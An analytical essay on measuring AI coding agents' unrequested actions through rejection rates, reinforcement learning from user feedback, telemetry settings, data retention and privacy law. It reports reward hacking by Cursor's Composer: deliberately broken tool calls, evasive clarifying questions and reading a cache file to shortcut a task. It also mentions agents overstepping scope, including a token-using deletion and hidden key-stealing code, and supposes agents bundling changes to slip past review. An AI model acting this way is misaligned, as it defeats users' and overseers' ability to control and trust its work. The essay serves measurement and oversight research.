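Some users notice that an action is unrequested and approve it anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and similar errands. The assistant took 18 actions, each accompanied by a plain-language description. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond them.

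One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions but blocked only 59.6% of the unrequested ones, even though every action came with a prompt and a clear description. In the formula, *d* was about 0.6 and *f* about 0.06.

Their decisions varied greatly between actions that were equally unrequested:

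| Unrequested action | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

People evidently considered whether they wanted the action, not only whether they had asked for it. If an assistant's only unrequested actions were helpful phone calls, it would have a low rejection rate however often it exceeded its instructions.

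The design of the permission system also affected how many unrequested actions people stopped. A second group of 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the system then asked them about unrequested actions, they denied only 33%. Including the actions that a "never" rule blocked automatically, this group stopped about 40%, while the group that decided everything case by case stopped about 60%.

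The assistant's actions were the same for both groups, so the difference can't have come from its behavior. The difference may partly reflect who was in each group, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting participants after random assignment had ended. The participants were also not developers and had nothing real at stake. Still, the experiment shows that the same unrequested actions can produce quite different rejection rates. Participants' sense of control did not reliably differ between the groups, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't have revealed the difference in rejection rates.

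Asking fewer questions didn't make people stricter either. For a third group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. This group spent about 12 seconds per decision but blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts. But a session with 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to set in.

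Developers say they care about scope. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they intervene when an agent changes more than they requested. Developers are therefore probably more likely to reject an unrequested call than a requested one, so the rejection rate is some evidence of whether an agent stayed in scope.

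Anthropic's own cases suggest that rejections miss some overeager actions. To test its safeguards, the company gathered 52 real examples from its employees' sessions. Employees had denied some of these actions, but others came to light only when someone flagged them afterward.

### Objections that never reach the log

A user may object to an edit without the tool recording a rejection, for example by deleting the code before committing it. Few developers keep records that would fill this gap. Only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit their agents' actions.

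A user's strongest objection is to abandon the session, which may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that SWE-chat's average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero. Zero is a harsh score, though, because someone who closes a session without committing anything may have received a good explanation of their code.

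Missing sessions could distort a rejection rate in either direction. Suppose users reject 5% of calls in recorded sessions, but 20% of all sessions are abandoned and go unrecorded. Assume every session has the same number of calls. If users reject 25% of calls before abandoning a session, the true rate is 9%. If they close the window at the first sign of trouble and reject nothing, the true rate is only 4%, even though it includes the least satisfied users.

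### When acceptance becomes a training signal

A rejection rate is harder to interpret when a vendor trains its model on users' responses, because the training shifts the agent toward whatever users accept more often. Cursor has described training on users' responses for two of its products.

The simpler case is Tab, which suggests the user's next edit as they type. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and makes actions with high rewards more likely. They illustrate the method with the following rule.

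| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If a suggestion has a chance *a* of being accepted, its expected reward is 0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* − 0.25, so showing it is worthwhile only if *a* is above 25%. Cursor's actual rule is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

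The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75.

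This is a clear improvement for an autocomplete tool like Tab, which has no instructions to exceed. But the same rule could reward an agent for exceeding its instructions. If a vendor applied it to an agent whose user accepts or rejects every call, an unrequested call would receive an average reward of 0.75 − *d*, which is 0.15 with users as strict as the careful team and 0.45 with users as strict as the hands-off team. Adding unrequested calls would increase the agent's total reward as long as users rejected fewer than 75% of them.

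Cursor doesn't report using this rule for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a broader process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. The post doesn't give the full reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.

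Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These modest gains may mean that Composer wrote better code or made fewer unrequested edits, but an unrequested edit also persists and draws no complaint if the user overlooks it.

Jackson and colleagues found two ways in which training had led Composer to earn better rewards without doing better work:

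- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples.
- **Clarifying questions.** Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Left alone, this would have caused a steep drop in how often it edited. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

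The clarifying questions matter most for judging scope. A team that looked only at rejected edits might have thought Composer was getting more careful about staying within its instructions, when it was also avoiding work that users had requested. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid overeager editing, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often.

An agent trained for acceptance can get fewer rejections by staying in scope or by proposing less. It could also make its excess work easy to accept, for instance by putting an unrequested change in the same edit as a badly needed fix, so that users can't refuse one without losing the other, or by describing an optional addition as necessary. Cursor reports no example of this. It would be hard to detect from measures of acceptance and persistence, because users would accept and keep the extra work just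 as they would if they were satisfied with it.

Vendors can reduce the problem by also rewarding restraint directly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions that rewards correct, succinct and well-engineered code. The training also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tool calls, turns and words the model uses. This discourages extra work whether or not a user would have objected to it. But each additional step adds a smaller penalty as the task gets longer, so the deterrent is weakest in long sessions, where an extra edit may also be hardest for users to notice.

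As a side effect of its training, Composer 2 at times began using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. This habit would leave users with fewer edits to reject in an editor like VS Code, which offers Keep and Undo only for changes made with the agent's editing tools.

Cursor separately tested Composer 2 on questions it should answer without editing any code. A test like this measures one kind of unrequested action whether or not the user objects. It would also detect a model that had learned to make unrequested edits more acceptable to users, which a rejection rate would not.

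Training on simulated tasks removes users from the reward, but not the model's incentive to exploit it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

### Comparing versions under the same review conditions

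Rejection rates can still help compare two versions of an agent if users review both under the same conditions. If *p*, *d* and *f* don't change, the difference between the rejection rates is *p*(*d* − *f*) times the difference in *o*. As long as users reject unrequested calls more often than requested ones, the version with a smaller share of unrequested calls will have the lower rejection rate.

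Randomized product tests come close to this. When a company assigns users to versions at random, each group should have a similar mix of careful and careless reviewers and similar permission settings. Both groups also use the agent during the same weeks, so a gradual decline in attention affects them alike. A difference between this month's rejection rate and last month's could instead come from changes in the reviewers, their settings or their attention.

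Vendors already run tests of this kind. Cursor compares versions of its agent by the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, and by having a language model read users' replies to the agent's first output. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared designs of the open-source agent OpenHands using feedback from a platform with over 15,000 users. The study trained a model to predict satisfaction where users had given no rating, and combined its predictions with the real ratings. This made the margins of error 40% narrower than in a standard A/B test, which would need almost three times as many ratings to match them.

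When users review lightly, even a fair comparison of rejection rates can have little statistical power to detect a real improvement, such as a new version halving the share of unrequested calls from 5% to 2.5%.

| | Careful team | Hands-off team |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate, old version | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Rejection rate, new version | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Calls needed per version to detect the change reliably | About 3,000 | About 33,000 |

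The last row uses a standard rule of thumb and treats calls as independent. Calls in the same session usually aren't independent, so a real test would need more calls. A company whose users mostly auto-approve could halve its agent's overreach and see no clear change in rejections.

Random assignment also can't guarantee that *p*, *d* and *f* stay the same, because the new version may change how people review. If it writes more persuasive explanations, *d* may fall. If it makes more of its changes through commands that a saved rule allows, *p* falls. The test would then correctly show that the new version causes fewer rejections, but not that it takes fewer unrequested actions. Reporting how many edits each version proposed and how many prompts its users saw would reveal some of these changes, but not whether the explanations became more persuasive.

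Benchmarks can measure overeager actions without relying on a reviewer to notice them. *Overeager Coding Agents* checks the tool calls themselves in 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Changing only the underlying model within one agent product shifted the rate of overeager actions by up to 15.9 percentage points. However, the tasks are artificial, and a prompt that spells out what the agent may do can undermine the test, because the agent can follow that text instead of inferring the limits.

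## Privacy rules and gaps in the logs

Researchers who build a benchmark write the agent's instructions, so they can check its actions against them. To do the same for a real session, an analyst needs the text of the request and a description of what the agent did. Coding tools usually leave both out of their logs by default because prompts and commands can contain passwords, customers' names or a company's unreleased code. Analysts are left mostly with records of clicks, from which they can easily count how often developers refuse an agent but will struggle to learn what was refused.

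### Three records of one session

A session can leave three separate records, each with different readers.

| Record | What it contains by default | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's telemetry | In Claude Code, data on speed, reliability and usage, without code or file paths | The vendor |
| The employer's export | Nothing until someone turns it on, then events and counts with little text | Whoever runs the employer's logging system |
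| The transcript on the user's machine | The full session in plain text | The user, and anyone else with access to the user's files |

Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the first and third records. Users can turn off the vendor's telemetry, and it is normally off when a company uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The employer's export is separate, and Anthropic never receives it.

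The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor also receives the text of the session. This text is separate from the telemetry, and different rules govern how long the vendor keeps it and how it may use it. A vendor that promises its telemetry contains no code may therefore still handle the code.

Users sometimes choose to send a vendor their transcripts. Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. After a user rates a session, Claude Code may also ask to upload the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months and doesn't use for training. These transcripts contain the data needed to study unrequested actions, but people who send feedback may have had unusually bad sessions.

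Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a researcher who asks volunteers for old sessions will often get only the last month's.

Some employers can now read transcripts without access to the developer's machine. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta feature that lets compliance and security teams at companies on the Claude Enterprise plan retrieve prompts, replies and tool activity, together with the developer's verified email address. The announcement mentions the content of web calls and calls to connected outside tools, but not shell commands or file edits, so it's unclear how fully the transcripts include those.

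According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores these transcripts for six years unless the customer has set a different period. A developer's own copy of a session can therefore disappear after a month while the employer's copy remains for years.

### What the exports leave out

By default, Claude Code's export gives an employer the length of each prompt but not the text. It also leaves out the agent's replies, the commands the agent proposed and the arguments of its other tool calls. Anthropic provides one setting that adds the prompt text, another that adds the replies, and a third that adds the commands and other arguments.

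The export includes the developer's email address whenever Claude Code has it. If the developer connects with an API key or through a cloud provider, the export contains only a random identifier for the installation. Deleting one configuration file creates a new identifier, so one developer can appear in the logs as two.

VS Code leaves out content and identity by default. One setting adds prompts, replies, tool arguments and results, and another adds the developer's account name, computer username and machine name. The identity setting currently works only for sessions in the editor's local harness.

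To judge whether an agent exceeded its instructions, an analyst needs the text of both the request and the action, but doesn't need to know who wrote the request. By default, Claude Code's logs can show that a particular developer refused a shell command at 3:42 p.m., but not what the command was or what the developer had asked for.

Leaving out names doesn't always make a log anonymous. VS Code's default traces can include the project's repository address, current branch and current commit. Microsoft describes the default attributes as free of personally identifiable information, but colleagues could easily identify a developer from a branch named `anna/fix-login`.

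Turning on the VS Code export can reduce what a developer sees. In sessions that use the Copilot harness, the editor's debug panel captures full prompts and replies while the export is off. Once the export is on, the panel captures that text only if the content setting is also on.

Employers can also make these choices centrally. GitHub's July 2026 announcement, *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI*, describes how administrators can decide where Copilot's data goes, whether it includes content, and whether developers can change these settings.

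GitHub states that the employer's value always takes precedence over a developer's, but Microsoft warns in its guide that environment variables on a developer's machine can still override the employer's value in the Copilot Chat extension. An employer should therefore check what arrives from each machine before treating missing text as a sign that nothing happened.

VS Code disables its Claude harness when these centrally managed settings apply, so a company that uses them has no Claude sessions from that harness to compare with its Copilot sessions.

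Claude Code lets an employer lock the export destination, but a developer can still turn off the export of a type of data unless the employer locks that setting too. Developers who turn off logging may use agents differently from their colleagues, which would bias any comparison based on the remaining logs.

### One rejected command with the settings off and on

In this invented example, a developer types "Fix the spelling mistake on the pricing page". Claude Code asks to run `npm update`, which upgrades the project's libraries, and the developer chooses "No". The employer's export would contain the following.

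| What the analyst wants to know | Default export | With tool details | With tool details and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refused | The developer's email address | The same | The same |
| Which tool | `Bash`, the shell tool | The same | The same |
| Decision and source | `reject`, `user_reject` | The same | The same |
| What the agent wanted to do | Not included | `npm update` | `npm update` |
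| What the developer had asked for | A prompt of 44 characters | A prompt of 44 characters | The full sentence |

Only the last column shows that the upgrade was unrelated to the request. With tool details alone, the analyst can't rule out that the developer had asked for an upgrade and then decided to wait. With the default export, the same record could describe an attempt to delete a database or to list the files in a folder.

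A rejected file edit is harder to examine in Claude Code's logs than a rejected command. With tool details turned on, the decision event includes the full shell command, but Anthropic lists no equivalent details for edits in that event. The file path is in the tool result event, which a rejected call never produces. An employer would need to turn on Claude Code's tracing feature, which is still in beta, to see which file the developer had refused to let it edit.

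Even the prompt and the command may not show whether an agent exceeded its instructions, because a project can have standing instructions, such as "never upgrade packages without asking", that don't appear in any user prompt. The most complete logging setting exports everything Claude Code sends to the model, including the system prompt and the whole conversation, which should cover such instructions. But by default it cuts each record off at about 60 KB. Companies that need longer conversations can raise the limit, if their logging system accepts larger records, or save the conversations as separate files.

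That setting also removes Claude's extended thinking, and an employer can't change this. The export therefore lacks the kind of reasoning that Lim and Neo used to interpret an agent's unrequested edit.

Adding text to the logs creates privacy risks. A command may contain a password, and one setting can export the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic recommends that employers filter out sensitive values, but filtering may remove the value that shows what the agent did.

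An employer could limit the exposure by keeping text only for rejected calls. It could then sort the rejections by cause, but it would lose the text of every unrequested action that a developer or a saved rule had accepted. Those can far outnumber the unrequested actions that people stop, as the example of the two invented teams in the previous section showed.

### What vendors keep and use for training

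A vendor can reexamine old sessions only if it still has their text and its terms allow the analysis. The table gives Anthropic's standard terms and GitHub's terms for business customers. The GitHub rows come from *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, and describe the terms as of November 2025.

| Account | How long the vendor keeps prompts and replies | Use for training |
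|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's individual plans, training allowed | 5 years | Yes |
| Anthropic's individual plans, training refused | 30 days | No, with an exception for safety reviews |
| Anthropic's business plans and API | 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise, chat and completions in an editor | Not at all | No |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise, most other use | 28 days | No |

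GitHub keeps business customers' Copilot usage data for two years. In 2024, GitHub said this data included accepted and dismissed completions, linked to pseudonymous identifiers. If the same retention rules cover agents' edits, GitHub could chart two years of rejections in code editors but couldn't check the prompts to see how many of the rejected edits users hadn't asked for.

The cloud version of Copilot's agent is an exception. GitHub keeps its session logs for as long as the account exists, because the service needs them. These logs might support a longer study, although users of a cloud agent have fewer chances to object while it works.

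Individual Copilot users have different terms. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. The data can include prompts, surrounding code, file names and the suggestions that users accept or modify. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub uses prompts and code snippets from work in private repositories, but not the code stored there. It also excludes all enterprise repositories.

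GitHub explains the change partly by citing an earlier trial with data from Microsoft employees, which it says raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. As with Cursor's training, a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that an agent stayed within its instructions.

Anthropic lets people on its individual plans choose whether their data can be used to train its models. *Is my data used for model training?* describes an exception for safety reviews. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company may use it, even if the person has opted out, to improve how it detects violations of its usage policy and enforces that policy. This can include training models for its safeguards team.

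Some businesses arrange for zero data retention, which means the vendor doesn't store prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic offers this to qualified Enterprise customers for Claude Code, according to its *Zero data retention*. Anthropic can still keep a session for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. The business's arrangement also doesn't cover developers who sign in with a personal account.

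Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a stricter rule for the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic must keep their prompts and replies for at least 30 days, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Automated systems check this data for harmful content. They could in principle check for overreach too, but Anthropic doesn't list that as a purpose.

Companies that objected to the rule are getting an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until it is available, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026. OpenAI also offers approved business customers zero retention with its most capable models. As these arrangements spread, vendors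 will have less text from company sessions, and studies of those sessions will depend more on the companies.

OpenAI and Cursor also treat individuals and businesses differently. As of 2025, OpenAI didn't train on business customers' data by default, but it did train on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opted out. Cursor promised that code from users in Privacy Mode, which was on by default for teams, wouldn't be used for training. If Cursor applies the same rule to its Composer model, the developers whose reactions help train it are mostly individuals who left Privacy Mode off.

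### Data protection law and works councils

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person. This includes a log that links an email address to each accepted and rejected command. The regulation still applies after the address is replaced with a code if the employer can match the code to a developer.

The GDPR requires an employer to collect personal data for a specific purpose, collect only what is necessary for it, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. A company that wants to find out whether an agent oversteps has a good argument for collecting some prompts and commands, but a much weaker one for recording which developer typed them. It could therefore remove email addresses before storing the events, although names may still appear in the logged text.

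Employees' consent is often a poor legal basis for this kind of logging, because they may feel unable to refuse their employer. Companies more often rely on a legitimate interest, which they have to weigh against the developers' interests. Systematic monitoring of staff usually also requires a written risk assessment.

Under the GDPR, an organization that has collected data for another purpose can often reuse it for scientific research, provided it applies safeguards such as pseudonymization. This doesn't entitle outside researchers to a company's logs, and it doesn't override the company's trade secrets or customer contracts.

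German employers face a further condition if their staff have elected a works council, a body that represents employees within a company. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this broadly, so a system can fall under the rule if it is suitable for monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way.

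This rule would probably cover Claude Code's export. Besides decisions and email addresses, Anthropic lists measures of lines changed, commits created and the time a user spends actively typing or reading. A German company with a works council would therefore normally need the council's agreement before turning the export on, even with prompts and commands left out. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

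In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the data that the vendor collected. That reason would not apply to an employer that exports its developers' decisions to its own system, where it can read them.

A works council might accept logging if the company removes names and reports results only for whole teams. Researchers could still study unrequested actions under those terms, because they can count actions without comparing developers. They would find it harder to tell whether a few people account for most of the rejections, or whether individual developers become less careful over time.

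A works agreement can't weaken the GDPR's protections, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. US employers generally have more freedom to monitor company devices, although some states require them to notify staff. Studies based on employers' logs may therefore overrepresent American companies.

### Vendor analysis in aggregate

Vendors have access to far more sessions than anyone else, including sessions with private code, but their privacy rules limit how closely their researchers can examine them. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify the data, and its staff couldn't inspect the underlying records by hand. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

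One group of actions from Anthropic's API involved building hidden code to steal access keys and disguising it as ordinary features. Anthropic believes that many such actions came from safety tests, but it could not confirm this. A study of overreach would face the same problem if a deletion that looked unrequested came from a test built to provoke one.

In part of its API analysis, Anthropic also excluded groups with too few customers or distinct tool calls. This protects customers, since a small group could reveal what one company was doing. But it may also hide rare, serious events. If agents deleted live databases without permission at only two companies, such a minimum could remove both cases from the published results.

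Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions when customers build their own agents. It therefore studied these agents' tool calls one at a time and couldn't follow how a series of actions developed. With Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish.

Outside researchers can't repeat any of this work, so someone who prefers a stricter definition of an unrequested action would have to persuade Anthropic to rerun the analysis.

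### Public logs and donated sessions

The two main public collections of transcripts, saved with SpecStory and Entire, depend on developers who share their own sessions. These sessions are the best available evidence on individual cases because anyone can read them in full and dispute a researcher's labels.

A developer who publishes a transcript hasn't necessarily agreed to take part in a study. They may have committed a SpecStory file with the rest of the project without thinking about who would read it. They also can't consent for a colleague whose name appears in an error message or a customer whose record the agent opened. Deleting the file later doesn't remove copies other people have made.

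Public datasets therefore rely on automated redaction, in which software searches for secrets and personal details and replaces them. The software finds access keys with a known format more easily than confidential product plans. For example, when users upload a transcript to Anthropic after rating a session, Claude Code first removes known patterns of keys and tokens but sends source code and the rest of the conversation unchanged.

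Redaction can also hide the evidence that an agent overstepped. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete account 4471 and it deletes account 4417 instead, a log with the account numbers redacted may not show the difference.

| | Original | The same placeholder for every account | Numbered placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Delete account 4471 | Delete account [REMOVED] | Delete account [ACCOUNT-1] |
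| Agent's command | `delete-account 4417` | `delete-account [REMOVED]` | `delete-account [ACCOUNT-2]` |

If the same placeholder replaces both account numbers, the agent seems to have done what the user asked. Numbered placeholders hide both numbers but still show that they differ. The choice of placeholder would also matter for the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. If software replaced every token with the same word, a reader might not notice that the agent had found the token itself.

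Other datasets contain sessions that developers donated. Donation makes consent clearer than collecting files from public repositories does, and developers can contribute work they would never publish on GitHub. In ACT-2.5B, one such dataset, 17 of 200 sampled sessions (8.5%) were left out of the release. Because the sample is small, the share in the whole collection could plausibly be between 5% and 13%.

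A loss of that size matters if the withheld sessions differ from the released ones. They may, because a session is more likely to contain private material when the agent has searched through credentials, opened customer data or connected to a live system. Suppose that 8% of the 183 released sessions contain an unrequested action, and that half of the 17 withheld ones do. The rate across all 200 sessions would then be almost 12%, and a researcher who used only the released sessions would miss more than a third of the cases.

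### Anonymised traces and simulated users

Researchers can release more sessions if they remove more information from each one. TraceLab does this by providing anonymised traces of agents' work. A trace can preserve the order and timing of tool calls, which is enough to study how long agents work or how often they repeat a failed command.

Leaving the text of prompts out of logs matters most for questions about scope. For example, a trace might show a prompt, three file reads, an edit and an installation. All of these steps may have been necessary if the user asked for a new library, but the installation was almost certainly unrequested if the user asked for a spelling correction. Without the text of the prompt, the trace looks the same in both cases, and no statistical method can distinguish them.

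A short summary of the request, such as "correct text on one page", could give reviewers enough information to judge the installation without revealing the prompt. But a person or a model has to write the summary before the original request is deleted. If the summary leaves out "and update the libraries while you're there", the update will look like something the agent did without permission.

Simulated users, like those in Kim and colleagues' *SWE-WhatIf*, avoid some of these problems because they can produce new conversations without exposing more real people's data. Researchers can read these replays in full and repeat them with another agent.

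Simulations still need real sessions to start from, so gaps in the recordings carry over. If no recorded developer works under a bank's security rules, the simulated users won't have realistic reasons to enforce them. A replay also needs a working copy of the project, which is much easier to get for public code than for a company's internal systems.

The simulated user's objections don't always match what the real developer wanted, which is another source of error. A replay can show how an agent responds to a certain kind of correction, but not how often real developers would have noticed the problem and corrected it.

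### Who is missing

The largest gap is private company code. The sessions in SWE-chat and in Tang and colleagues' study all come from public repositories. Much professional software development happens in private repositories, where contracts and security policies prevent employees from sharing transcripts.

A larger sample of public sessions wouldn't close this gap. Suppose that 10% of all sessions involve public projects, and researchers know that exactly 8% of those contain an unrequested action. Without data on the private sessions, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 90.8%. The extremes are implausible, but more public sessions wouldn't narrow the range, because the public rate is already known exactly.

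Private sessions might contain more or less overreach than public ones. Company projects are more likely to be connected to live databases, internal services and deployment systems, which gives an agent more ways to do something nobody asked for. Developers might also write less careful prompts at work than when they know their transcripts will be public. But companies may restrict their agents more tightly and give them clearer written rules.

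Nanda and colleagues' study at Meta is the main exception, because they could use the text of private conversations inside the company. It shows that an employer can do this kind of analysis without publishing transcripts. But it covers only one company and its own agent, and outsiders can't check the individual judgments.

Companies with zero data retention are harder to study from outside because the vendor doesn't store ordinary session text. Many of the companies with the most sensitive code are probably in this group. Anthropic also excludes these companies' local sessions from the transcripts that employers can retrieve through its Compliance API. Developers may still have transcripts on their own machines, but only until the next cleanup deletes them.

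A company could have its works council's agreement, turn on every content setting and keep its logs for years, and still have no record of some of the work its developers most wanted to undo. Several tools list no event for restoring a checkpoint, and some delete the later messages when a user goes back to an earlier point.
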